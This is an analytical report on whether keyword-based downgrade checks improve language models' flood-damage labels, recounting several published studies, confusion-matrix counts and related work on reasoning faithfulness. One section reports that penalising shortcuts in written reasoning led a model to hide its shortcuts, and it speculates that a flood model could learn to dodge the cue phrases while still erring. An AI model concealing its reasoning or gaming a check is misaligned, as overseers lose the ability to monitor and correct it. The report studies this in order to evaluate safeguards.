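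| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Severity score | Recall, high damage | Recall, low damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tree model | 0.714 | 0.685 | 0.844 | 0.672 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.668 | 0.635 | 0.825 | 0.439 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.660 | 0.610 | 0.819 | 0.346 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.660 | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.383 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.809 | 0.591 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.644 | 0.601 | 0.801 | 0.458 | 0.48 |
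| Qwen3 30B | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.807 | 0.576 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.613 | 0.585 | 0.787 | 0.529 | 0.20 |

The low-damage column shows why someone would want a downgrade check here. Even after the check, every language model gave more than half of the undamaged cells a label that was too severe, and Llama did so for four in five. Undamaged cells with over-severe labels made up between 21% and 33% of the whole test set, so the check missed most of the errors it was meant to correct.

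The language models also missed many severely damaged cells. The best of them, GPT-5-mini, found 59%, compared with 67% for the tree model, and GPT-4o-mini found only 35%. The downgrade check lowered the language models' shares by up to 3.0 percentage points. That loss is small compared with the gap between the language models and the tree model, but it falls on the measure where the language models were already weakest relative to the tree model.

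The language models give a rationale for each label and need no training run, advantages that accuracy and recall don't measure. But on this test the tree model was also cheaper than five of the seven language models, even including the cost of training it. An agency with thousands of labeled records might do better to use the tree model than to improve the check.

### A rule in the opposite direction

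*CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026), another study of Harvey, describes a system that estimates the average damage to buildings in each ZIP code. One part uses tweets, calls to the city's service line and rainfall records, and another uses aerial photographs. The photographs can raise the text-based estimate but never lower it. They date from 31 August, after most of the water had drained, so a dry-looking street is poor evidence that the flood did little damage.

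Xiao and colleagues ran the system with and without the photographs, but did not test this rule by itself. With the photographs, the average error of the damage estimates increased for three of the four models, most of all for GPT-5-mini, from 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. It fell slightly for the fourth, Qwen 3.5. The rule lets photographs only raise an estimate, so if the text estimates were the same in both runs, the increases in error came from estimates that were too high.

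The two rules deal with different weaknesses in the evidence. The date of the photographs gave Xiao and colleagues a specific reason to distrust one source when it indicated low damage. R2RAG-Flood's rule treats mild or uncertain wording in a rationale as a reason to lower the label, regardless of why the model used it. A model may write "uncertain" because the damage was slight, or because it lacks the facts needed to recognise severe damage.

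### The role of the rationale

Huang and colleagues conclude that how much the check helps depends on the quality of the rationales. They describe it as a light calibration step that corrects some over-severe labels, and they expect it to be most useful for models that assign high labels on weak evidence.

The reported scores for the rationales support part of this. One score measures how often the rationale implies the same label the model gave. It was above 0.999 for the four GPT models and Llama, 0.88 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.82 for Qwen3. When a model's rationales nearly always fit its labels, there are few contradictions for the rule to detect. DeepSeek-R1's rationales fitted less well, and the check changed more of its labels. The check also lowered recall for high damage more for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-4.1, so a contradiction may come from a bad rationale attached to a correct label.

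A rationale that agrees with the label may still be inaccurate. Another score measures the share of a rationale's statements about factors, such as that the elevation is high and therefore protective, that fit the actual numbers and accepted knowledge about floods. Each of the seven models averaged between 0.37 and 0.47. The automated scoring may have rejected some reasonable statements. Even so, the scores give little reason to trust a rationale as a description of the cell, and in most cases the rule matches its cue lists against no other information about the cell.

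### How far the results carry

The experiment covers one storm in one county. Another flood could differ in ways that affect how well the rule works, such as how often the models overrate damage or how completely residents file claims. Huang and colleagues plan to add other regions and storms and to have experts help revise the cue lists.

The results also come from a single run of each model. The direction of the change in recall doesn't depend on the run, but its size does, and one run can't show how much that size would vary. This matters more for macro-F1, where the changes are so small that another run could easily reverse their sign.

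All seven models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may write better rationales and make fewer over-severe errors, which would leave the check less to correct. They still might not match a trained model. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 language models, including the much newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on wildfire tasks. A trained classifier beat every language model run at forecasting fire danger. It scored 0.851 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all possible cutoffs, while the best of the six main language models scored 0.697. None of these runs used a downgrade check.

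The same experiments are a reason for some caution about using neighbours as supporting evidence. Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict how many firefighters a fire would need the next day and gave them up to six similar past cases. Two models mostly repeated the median of those cases, one of them on 284 of 300 questions, and the extra cases increased the error for five of the six main models. Neighbours clearly helped in the flood experiment, but if a flood model relies on them in a similar way, a check that uses them again counts the same evidence twice.

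Comparing configurations IV and V doesn't by itself show whether the cue lists identified the high labels that were wrong. Lowering the same number of high labels at random would also have changed only a few per cent of labels and reduced recall for high damage. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know how many of the lowered labels were originally wrong.

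## Counting the good and bad downgrades in the flood experiment

Huang and colleagues publish enough data to count the good and bad downgrades for two of their seven models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. An appendix contains confusion matrices for both models with the downgrade check off and on. The paper doesn't count the individual changes, so the counts below are this report's own calculations from those matrices.

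### Recovering each change

The check can only lower a label, and only by one level, so comparing a model's two matrices shows every change. Of the 1,877 test cells whose true level is low, DeepSeek-R1 labeled 865 low, 765 medium and 247 high without the check, and 900 low, 820 medium and 157 high with it. The 90 cells no longer labeled high must have moved to medium, and the 35 additional low labels must have come from medium, which matches the net increase of 55 medium labels.

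The same subtraction works for the cells with medium and high damage.

| Change | True level | Effect | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High to medium | Low | Closer, still wrong | 70 | 90 |
| High to medium | Medium | Corrected | 16 | 25 |
| High to medium | High | Right label made wrong | 6 | 20 |
| Medium to low | Low | Corrected | 0 | 35 |
| Medium to low | Medium | Right label made wrong | 0 | 50 |
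| Medium to low | High | Too low, made lower | 0 | 15 |
| All changes | | | 92 | 235 |

The totals are 2.0% and 5.1% of the 4,614 test cells, the same trigger rates that the paper reports.

For GPT-4.1, the check corrected 16 labels and made six correct ones wrong, a net gain of ten correct labels. For DeepSeek-R1, it corrected 60 labels but made 70 correct ones wrong, so ten fewer were right. It also lowered 15 of that model's labels that were already too low, which brings the model's false downgrades to 85.

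The check left most of the over-severe labels unchanged. Of GPT-4.1's 1,121, it corrected 16, moved 70 closer to the correct label and missed the other 1,035. The largest group was 830 undamaged cells that the model had labeled medium. Only the medium-to-low clause could have corrected those, and it never fired for GPT-4.1. The 70 labels that moved closer were for undamaged cells lowered from high to medium, which brought the number of undamaged cells at medium to 900.

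### Did the check find the wrong high labels?

For both models, the check picked out wrong labels more often than random selection would. GPT-4.1 labeled 593 cells high, and 291 of those labels (49%) were wrong. A random sample of 92 would have included about 45 wrong labels, while 86 of the 92 that the check picked were wrong.

In the precision formula, f is 92 ÷ 593, or 15.5%, and e is 86 ÷ 92, or 93.5%. The formula gives:

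change in precision = 92/501 × (0.935 − 0.491) = 8.2 percentage points

The precision of the high label rises from 50.9% to 59.1%. The six false downgrades account for the whole drop in recall.

DeepSeek-R1 labeled 770 cells high and was wrong about 441 of them (57%). The check downgraded 135 of the 770, including 115 that were wrong. A random selection of 135 would have included about 77 wrong labels. The downgrades raised the precision of the high label from 42.7% to 48.7%.

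For GPT-4.1, the check was about 15 times as likely to fire on a wrong high label as on a right one, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was about four times as likely. The check uses no new facts about the cell, so the rationales evidently contained some information that the models had not used when they chose the label.

### Why the second clause did worse

The medium-to-low clause lowered 100 of DeepSeek-R1's labels. Of those cells, 35 were truly low, 50 were medium and 15 were high, so the clause corrected 35 labels and made 50 right ones wrong, a net loss of 15. The high-to-medium clause corrected 25 labels and made 20 right ones wrong, a net gain of five. Without the medium-to-low clause, DeepSeek-R1 would have ended with five more right labels instead of ten fewer.

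High is the top level, so a wrong high label is always too severe, and any sign that it is wrong is a reason to lower it. But a medium label can be wrong in either direction. Of DeepSeek-R1's 1,055 wrong medium labels, 765 were too severe and 290 were not severe enough. The clause fired more often on wrong medium labels than on right ones, but it did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. It fired on 4.6% of the labels that were too severe, 5.2% of those that were not severe enough, and 2.8% of the right ones.

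This is an example of the limit on relabeling that Shakarian and colleagues prove. The clause passes their test for detecting errors, since half of the medium labels it withdrew were wrong, compared with an ordinary error rate of 37% for that label. But it fails at choosing a new label. Only 35% of the cells it changed to low were truly low, so the precision of DeepSeek-R1's low label fell from 86.5% to 81.8%.

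A low label takes a cell off an emergency manager's inspection list. The number of damaged cells that DeepSeek-R1 labeled low rose from 135 to 200, and the number of severely damaged cells among them rose from 55 to 70. A team that tracked only the recall of the high label would notice the 20 severely damaged cells that fell from high to medium but overlook the 15 that fell from medium to low, because a medium label already counted as a miss.

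The 35 corrections may include some mistakes, because the damage totals leave out flooded houses with neither an insurance claim nor an aid record. Liu and colleagues explain that the aid program refers families who earn more than 1.25 times the federal poverty line to loan programs, so the flooded houses of uninsured families above that line may be missing. If some of the 35 cells contained such houses, the clause made false downgrades there that the experiment counts as corrections. The missing records matter less for the high-to-medium clause, because if one of the 90 cells counted as undamaged really had medium damage, its new label was correct.

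Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the quality of their rationales. The counts partly support this, since 15% of the high labels that the check lowered for DeepSeek-R1 had been correct, compared with 7% for GPT-4.1. But the clause that lowered high labels still increased the number of correct labels for both models. DeepSeek-R1's net loss comes from a different clause, which had no effect on GPT-4.1's labels, so a designer could avoid the loss by deleting that clause, without waiting for better rationales.

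### One level down was usually too little

Even the successful clause rarely gave cells the correct new label. Of the 92 cells it moved to medium for GPT-4.1, 70 were actually low and only 16 were medium. The precision of the medium label therefore fell slightly, from 63.2% to 61.8%, although the precision of the high label rose.

If the check had moved those 92 cells straight to low, it would have made 70 labels right and six wrong, a net gain of 64 instead of ten. But six severely damaged cells and 16 moderately damaged ones would have gone to the bottom of the list. Compared with stopping at medium, moving the cells to low would have brought 70 labels closer to the truth and taken 22 further away. For DeepSeek-R1's 135 cells, it would have brought 90 closer and taken 45 further away.

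The one-level limit reduces accuracy a lot, but it may still be sensible. The extra step is worthwhile for GPT-4.1 only if the harm from a bad move is less than 3.2 times the benefit of a good one, and for DeepSeek-R1 only if it is less than twice the benefit. A city worried about missing damaged houses would probably reject the extra step for both models. It might be better to refer these cells to a person, because the check shows that the high label is doubtful but not which label should replace it.

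### How harmful could a false downgrade be?

The same calculation applies to the whole check. If every move of one level counts equally, the check made 86 helpful moves and six harmful ones for GPT-4.1. It is therefore a net benefit as long as the harm from one harmful move is less than about 14 times (86 ÷ 6) the benefit of one helpful move.

However, counting every level equally favors the check. Moving an undamaged cell from high to medium gets full credit, even though the city may still send an inspector there. The last column of the table below gives no credit for such partial corrections.

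| Model and clause | Helpful moves | Harmful moves | Break-even cost ratio | Ratio without partial corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, high to medium | 86 | 6 | 14.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, high to medium | 115 | 20 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, medium to low | 35 | 65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, both clauses | 150 | 85 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

A ratio below 1 means that the clause does more harm than good, even if a false downgrade does only as much harm as a justified one does good. The medium-to-low clause has a ratio below 1 under every way of counting. Whether the other clause does more good than harm depends on how soon after high cells the city inspects medium ones. If it inspects high cells this week and medium cells next month, moving an undamaged cell to medium saves an urgent visit and deserves most of the credit. If it inspects both within days, the move saves very little, and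 a false downgrade also does little harm.

The GPT-4.1 ratio is also less exact than it looks, because two or three more false downgrades would change it considerably.

Medical researchers count in a similar way. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes the net reclassification improvement, a measure of whether a new test improves predictions of risk. Among patients who later have the event, such as a heart attack, researchers take the share whose risk category rose and subtract the share whose category fell. They do the reverse among the other patients, then add the two results.

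If severe damage is the event, the DeepSeek-R1 check lowered the labels of 35 of the 674 severely damaged cells (5.2%) and 200 of the other 3,940 (5.1%). The two shares almost cancel in the measure, which makes the check appear to make no difference. The measure also counts all 200 downgrades in the second group as improvements, although 50 of them were on moderately damaged cells that already had the right label. Even without that problem, combining the two shares hides how different the groups are. An engineer who sees the two numbers separately can at least decide whether 35 lowered labels on severely damaged cells are acceptable.

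### Where the paper's numbers disagree

The counts are reliable only if the matrices are, and the matrices don't fully agree with the rest of the paper. Huang and colleagues published enough for a reader to find these disagreements. Such disagreements are common. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain defects. They found demonstrable errors in 22 papers, and in 16 the numbers implied an inconsistent confusion matrix. They could not check 29% of the individual results because the papers reported too little.

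The text gives the shares of cells with low and medium damage as 44.7% and 40.6%, but the matrices give 40.7% and 44.7%. The matrices are almost certainly right. They contain 2,737 damaged cells, and 2,128 right answers out of 2,737 rounds to 0.7775, GPT-4o-mini's reported accuracy on damaged cells. The shares in the text would imply about 2,551 damaged cells, and no whole number of right answers out of 2,551 rounds to 0.7775.

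*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops this kind of test, which checks whether the described experiment could have produced the reported scores. GPT-4.1's recall for high damage passes, since 296 of 674 cells gives the reported 0.4392. The recall figures for four of the seven models fail, including DeepSeek-R1's, where the matrix has 309 of 674, or 0.4585, but the reported figure is 0.4583. A few missing or unreadable answers could explain a gap that small.

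Other gaps are larger. The GPT-4.1 matrix with the check on gives a macro-F1 of 0.614 and a severity score of 0.811, but the paper reports 0.635 and 0.825. The reported accuracy and severity score imply that about 80 labels were wrong by two levels, but the matrix has 211, including 131 undamaged cells labeled high. The 70 partial corrections came from the same group of undamaged cells, so they are the least certain of the GPT-4.1 counts. The matrices also imply that the check raised macro-F1 by 0.007, more than twice the largest change the paper reports for any model.

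The DeepSeek-R1 counts look odd for another reason. All six are multiples of five, and the model's low labels add up to exactly 1,000 without the check and 1,100 with it. If the last digits were random, all six would be multiples of five about once in 15,600 tries. The pattern suggests that someone rounded or constructed some of the numbers. Huang and colleagues call the matrices "illustrative", which could mean this or only that the two models serve as examples.

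The most important conflict is over whether the check helped DeepSeek-R1. In the matrices, macro-F1 rose from 0.595 to 0.597 and the severity score from 0.791 to 0.798, but the paper's summary of the changes shows small losses on both. Every downgrade changes the severity score by the same amount, up or down, so a loss means that at least 118 of the 235 downgrades moved a label away from the truth, compared with 85 in the matrices. If the summary is right, the true break-even ratio is below 1 rather than 1.8.

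Both the summary and the matrices still imply that most of the harmful downgrades came from the medium-to-low clause. A harmful move from high to medium always lowers the recall of the high label, and both sources show that this recall fell by the equivalent of about 20 cells. The other harmful moves, 65 according to the matrices and at least 98 if the summary is right, must have come from the medium-to-low clause. For GPT-4.1, the reported recall also confirms the six false downgrades from high, but only the matrices support the 86 helpful moves in the ratio.

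## Rules that read the model's own explanation

R2RAG-Flood's downgrade check lowers a label when the model's rationale is worded too mildly or tentatively to support it. For example, if a model labels a street high but describes shallow water that soon drained away, a reader has reason to doubt the label. Lowering the label on that basis assumes that the rationale reflects both the evidence about the street and the model's real grounds for the label, that the cue lists distinguish severe damage from light damage, and that when the label and the rationale disagree, the error is in the label.

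### Running the cue lists on sample sentences

The assumption about the cue lists is the easiest to test because Huang and colleagues publish all 28 phrases. They also print the description and rationale that GPT-4.1 wrote for each of two cells, one near Mallard Lake and one near Willow Creek. None of the phrases occurs in these four texts. Both cells had medium damage, and GPT-4.1 argued for medium in both rationales. If it had given the same arguments but labeled the cells high, a program that searched for the phrases would not have corrected the labels.

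Both rationales express ideas from the lists in other words. In the Mallard Lake rationale, several factors "limit the likelihood of extreme losses", but the light list contains "limited", not "limit". The Willow Creek rationale describes opposing signals, neighbours with three different labels, and damage that is possible but "not necessarily catastrophic". Most readers would call that uncertain, but the rationale contains none of the five uncertainty phrases.

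Invented sentences show other ways the lists can fail. The table gives the result if a program searches for each phrase anywhere in the sentence, including inside longer words.

| Sentence | Phrases found | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Limited drainage will keep water in the houses. | Light: limited | Severe |
| The raised floors give only minor protection. | Light: minor | Severe |
| The flooding will not be shallow. | Light: shallow | Severe |
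| No major damage is likely. | Severe: major damage | Light |
| There was no indoor damage. | Light: no indoor; severe: indoor damage | Light |
| The main road is impassable. | Severe: impassable; light: passable | Severe |
| The evidence for high damage is unambiguous. | Uncertainty: ambiguous | Certain |
| Families waded through their kitchens. | None | Severe |

"Limited" is a particularly bad cue because people often use it to describe protection, and limited drainage or floor clearance makes damage worse. If a rationale justifies a high label by citing limited drainage and contains no other listed phrase, it matches only the light list. The rule would then lower the label because of evidence that supports a high one.

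Negation causes errors in both directions. "Will not be shallow" counts as a sign of light damage, and "no major damage" counts as a sign of severe damage, which could protect an over-severe label from a downgrade. Matching only whole words would fix the errors on "impassable" and "unambiguous", but the program would then miss "uncertainty" and "briefly". Longer word lists would catch more paraphrases but couldn't cover every way people might describe a flooded kitchen.

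A language model applies part of the rule and would interpret most of these sentences correctly, so the check is probably more accurate than it appears in the table.

### Severe phrases that the data can't support

"Water entered building", "prolonged" and "impassable" describe things that somebody would have to observe during or after the flood, and none of the 14 facts about each cell covers them. The prompt limits the model to the information provided, so a model that follows it has no grounds for writing these phrases, even about a badly damaged cell. Their absence is therefore weak evidence about the damage. A more general phrase such as "major damage" may appear, but it probably repeats the model's conclusion without adding evidence.

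The words on the light list are more general than those on the severe list. "Limited", "minor" and "localized" can describe almost any of the 14 facts, so ordinary writing about a cell is more likely to match the light list, whatever the true damage.

The same problem affects the condition for consulting neighbouring cells, which is that the cell's own description contains very few severe phrases. The prompt for these descriptions instructs the model to paraphrase the numbers and not to infer any risk, so practically every description will meet the condition. It therefore doesn't single out cases with weak evidence.

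Some of the mixed wording in the rationales also comes from the prompts, which require the reasoning for each training example to include one sentence that begins with "Despite" and resolves a conflict in the evidence. For a cell with high damage, that sentence will often mention a protective factor. Careful reasoning about a borderline cell should mention both sides anyway. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mentioned both sides and explained the trade-off in 70% of its rationales for borderline cells, compared with 5% for GPT-4o-mini. A check that treats mild wording as a sign of error may penalise the model that weighs the evidence more openly.

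### What the alignment scores measure

The table below allows a rough test of Huang and colleagues' explanation that the check helps more when rationales are good and fit their labels.

| Model | Label-rationale alignment | Labels lowered | Change in macro-F1 | Change in recall, high damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 1.8% | +0.0021 | −0.0087 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.000 | 2.0% | +0.0028 | −0.0094 |
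| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 2.1% | +0.0017 | −0.0102 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.000 | 3.6% | +0.0005 | −0.0218 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.821 | 4.2% | −0.0006 | −0.0241 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.999 | 4.7% | +0.0003 | −0.0264 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.880 | 5.1% | −0.0014 | −0.0295 |

The two models with low alignment are the only ones whose macro-F1 fell, which fits the explanation. Llama had almost perfect alignment, yet its macro-F1 rose by only 0.0003 and it lost more recall than Qwen3, the model with the lowest alignment. The models rank in the same order by recall lost as by share of labels lowered, partly because a check that fires more often has more chances to lower a correct label. Seven models are too few to establish much more.

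The other measures of rationale quality fit that explanation even less well. GPT-4o-mini scored lowest on all four, which include how often the rationale mentions the most informative facts and whether it interprets them in the right direction, yet the check gave it the second-largest gain in macro-F1 and the smallest loss of recall.

The alignment score predicts little because the program that calculates it first searches the rationale for a closing statement of the label. A rationale could mostly support a finding of light damage, end with the label "high" and still get a perfect score. For Llama, the score showed about three mismatches in 4,614 cells, whereas the check lowered about 217 labels.

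The check can also reduce the score, because a lowered label no longer agrees with a rationale that the model has already ended in "high". Huang and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the low scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. It can't be the whole reason, because the check changed 5.1% of DeepSeek-R1's labels, while about 12% of its rationales were misaligned. For Qwen3, the figures are 4.2% and 18%.

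By contrast, GPT-4.1 has a perfect score even though the check lowered 92 of its labels. Either the score used the labels from before the check, or the model wrote rationales that already ended with the lower label. In the second case, an auditor who reads the saved rationale may no longer find the contradiction that led to the downgrade.

### Does the reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

A rule that interprets the model's rationale perfectly can still go wrong if the model chose its label for reasons it didn't write down. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, see whether the written reasoning mentions it.

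*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer the user seemed to favor. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. Young also cites an earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, one of the seven models in the flood experiment.

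The labels of neighbouring cells could act as hints of this kind. A model might copy the nearest neighbour's label and then write a rationale about elevation and rainfall. The check would then look for flaws in an explanation that had nothing to do with the choice. The comparison is limited because the flood prompt asks the model to discuss the neighbours, which the Willow Creek rationale does at length, whereas Young's models were not asked to discuss the hints.

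The result also depends on which text the rule reads. Many recent models write private reasoning before a final answer. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. R2RAG-Flood's rationales are part of the model's output, so for a model that also reasons privately, the 28.6% figure is probably the better guide. Like any cue list, the keyword search has weaknesses. When Young applied three ways of classifying acknowledgements to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

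Hint experiments can show that a model's reasoning leaves something out, but not whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard tests for this. Researchers ask for the answer without reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer doesn't change after a serious mistake is inserted or filler replaces the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

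*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. Reasoning can appear sufficient without being necessary, because a model may get the answer directly from the prompt and write an explanation that fits. The flood experiment's alignment score can't detect this. The check may also consult the neighbours' reasoning for confirmation, but the model writes that reasoning to fit a label it already has.

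*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the influence of a model's reasoning on its answer depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well, but also that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled. A rationale for a cell with conflicting signals may therefore deserve more trust than one for an obvious case.

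*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes a test that would suit risk labels. The test changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. GPT-4.1's rationale for Mallard Lake is that 18 past flood claims outweigh the cell's natural protection. If that is the model's real reason, setting the number of claims to zero should change the cell's label to low.

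Training can also make reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which penalising shortcuts in the written reasoning made the model mention them less, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Similarly, a flood model trained to trigger the downgrade check less often might learn to avoid the listed phrases while making as many over-severe errors as before.

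### A wrong step and a right decision

A label may be right even when the check finds a real mistake in its rationale. *InsClaimBench* (2026) measures how often this happens in insurance, using 3,780 synthetic car, property and health claims. Six models decided whether the insurer should pay each claim and judged whether individual rules applied to it, with an average of about 23 rules per claim. Depending on the model, between 48% and 67% of the claims had a right payment decision and at least one wrong rule judgement.

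The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged the individual rules most accurately, divide the claims as follows.

| Rule judgements | Right payment decision | Wrong payment decision |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 31.85% | 5.05% |
| At least one wrong | 48.20% | 14.90% |

A check that detected every wrong rule judgement and reversed the payment decision each time would correct 14.90% of the decisions and change 48.20% from right to wrong. A wrong judgement is also a weak warning sign here, because it occurs with 75% of the wrong decisions and 60% of the right ones, making it only about 1.2 times as common when the decision is wrong. For Kimi K2.6, the ratio is about 1.1.

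The models judged the rules and made the payment decisions in separate requests, so a wrong judgement was not part of the reasoning behind the decision. If a model had been required to work through the rules before deciding, its steps and decisions might have been more consistent. Each claim also involves so many judgements that a single mistake is common and may not affect the outcome. Still, the experiment does show that a model can reach the right decision while misjudging part of the case.

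Some mistakes predict a wrong payment decision better than others. The models also answered three broader questions about each claim, namely whether the contract and claimant were eligible, what had happened and why, and whether the policy covered it. When GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about eligibility, its payment decision was wrong 63% of the time. When it was wrong about the event or its cause, which was much more common, the decision was wrong only 42% of the time. Reversing the decision would therefore correct slightly more decisions than it spoiled in the first group, but would make the second group less accurate.

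A model can get the payment right on two versions of a claim and still answer other questions about them incorrectly. *InsClaimBench* includes pairs of claims that differ in selected facts. In some pairs, the change reversed the correct answer to at least one of the three broader questions but left the correct payment the same. When a model got both payments right in these pairs, it still got at least one of the changed answers wrong 27% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. These percentages are based on only 111 to 147 pairs per model.

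A rationale can also support a wrong answer without any visible conflict. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, where a requirement has an exemption that something else can override. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of 68 scenarios about an invented law on spacecraft. It then answered each of the seven ten more times and was wrong every time. Most of these failures had disappeared by April under the same model name. Simpson and colleagues describe such failures as fluent justifications that don't follow the logic of the rule. A check that looks for contradictions between the justification and the answer will miss the error if the two agree.

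Simpson and colleagues recommend having a separate program apply the rule to the facts of the case. Their company is testing such a program for immigration decisions, so they have an interest in the comparison. The floor-height rule in the invented city works similarly. It can miss a fast current, but its result doesn't depend on how a rationale is worded.

### Using a mismatch as a reason for review

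Despite these objections, the check picked out wrong labels surprisingly well. Nearly all the high labels it lowered for GPT-4.1 were wrong, compared with about half of that model's high labels overall. Even a crude reading of an imperfect rationale can evidently be informative. Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

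That is a good reason to send a mismatch to a person, but a weaker reason to lower the label automatically, because medium was also the wrong label for most of those cells.

The reviewer needs the original facts about the case, since the rationale may omit the one that matters. The flag also has to be selective enough for the staff to keep up. For GPT-4.1, the flood check would have sent reviewers 2% of the cells, whereas a flag for any wrong rule judgement in *InsClaimBench* would have sent them 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims. A rationale that agrees with its label shouldn't exempt a case from a hard stop, because the model may be wrong in both.

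A label under review can stay unchanged until the reviewer decides. The check wrongly lowered GPT-4.1's labels for six severely damaged cells, which would have kept their places on the inspection list during a review.

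## Controlled tests in medicine and insurance

Researchers have run few controlled tests of rule checks outside flood prediction, and none of the six studies below tests a lowering rule on its own. Together they cover the other things a rule can do, such as raising a label, blocking an output or sending the case to a person. Some also show how often a rule fires on something that was already right.

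### Rules that change the label

When an orthopedic clinic sends patients for ultrasound scans of lumps under the skin, someone has to decide which of the short written reports need a quick response. Ülgen, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports*, trained a model to sort such reports into three colors at a hospital in Ankara. Green means nothing significant, yellow means a finding that can wait, and red means a possibly urgent one, such as a hematoma, a torn muscle or a suspected cancer. The model is a Turkish version of BERT, a small language model that can classify text but doesn't write a rationale. The team trained it on 315 labeled reports and tested it on 40 others.

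Ülgen and colleagues then added two rules that run after the model. The lowering rule forces the label to green if the report contains a phrase such as "no mass was seen", and the raising rule forces it to red if the report contains a word such as "hematoma" or "abscess". The lowering rule is a downgrade check without the flood rule's one-level limit, so it can move a report from red straight to green.

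If both rules match, the lowering rule takes precedence. Ülgen and colleagues chose this order to keep clearly negative reports from being marked urgent. It works for a report that reads "No mass was seen and there is no hematoma", where the hematoma is ruled out. But it would also turn "No mass was seen. There is a large hematoma in the calf" green, although that report should be red under the clinic's own guideline. The opposite order would label the second report correctly but lead to an unnecessary urgent appointment for the first.

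The rules changed five of the 40 test labels, and accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, or from 37 correct labels to 34. These numbers mean that the rules either spoiled four correct labels and corrected one, or spoiled three and replaced two wrong labels with other wrong ones. The model had made only three mistakes, so the rules had far more correct labels to spoil than wrong ones to fix. In both cases the rules changed wrong labels more often than random selection would, since one or two of the five changed labels had been wrong, compared with three of all 40. As in the theory, that was not enough to improve accuracy.

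These counts assume that both accuracies are simple shares of 40 reports. Another accuracy in the same table, 0.86, doesn't match any whole number of reports out of 40, so some of the figures may be averages.

The experiment provides little evidence about the lowering rule in particular. Ülgen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to yellow reports that turned red, which only the raising rule can cause, and they report no separate result for each rule. The sample is also very small. If the rules were as likely to correct a label as to spoil one, a result this bad would come up by chance at least one time in eight. The rules would also have had more to correct if the model had been wrong more often. Ülgen and colleagues tested the model without the rules on 39 reports from an earlier year, and it found only four of the six urgent ones.

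A gentler method adds the number of matching keywords for each level to the model's own scores instead of overriding its label. This also lowered accuracy, and in the main test it found only five of the seven urgent reports, down from all seven. The final system uses neither method.

### Rules that block an entry

A rule can also stop an output and leave the model to produce a better one. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues tested such rules on six agents (language models that use software tools to carry out a task). The agents worked in a simulated German radiology department, where they recorded whether anyone had passed on an important finding, prepared the radiology notes for meetings about cancer patients, and updated the status of follow-up scans.

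Three radiologists revised the 48 invented scenarios and agreed on the correct handling. Of these scenarios, 43 also had a second version with a misleading statement from outside the department, such as a letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three conditions, for a total of 1,638 runs. The first condition had only ordinary access controls. The second added 11 fixed rules, and the third added a language model as another checker.

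The rules apply just before the agent saves an entry. They check, for example, that a cited report exists, is the current version and belongs to the right examination, and that the records contain evidence of any phone call or scan the agent mentions. If a rule blocks the entry, the agent gets the reason and can revise the entry up to twice.

Without the rules, 19.4% of runs contained at least one high-severity error, such as a wrong side or a finding that the agent falsely recorded as excluded. With the rules, the share was 16.7%. This reduction of 2.8 percentage points is uncertain because the data are also consistent with a small increase. Adding the language model checker lowered the share to 13.2%, and the data support a reduction from the two safeguards together.

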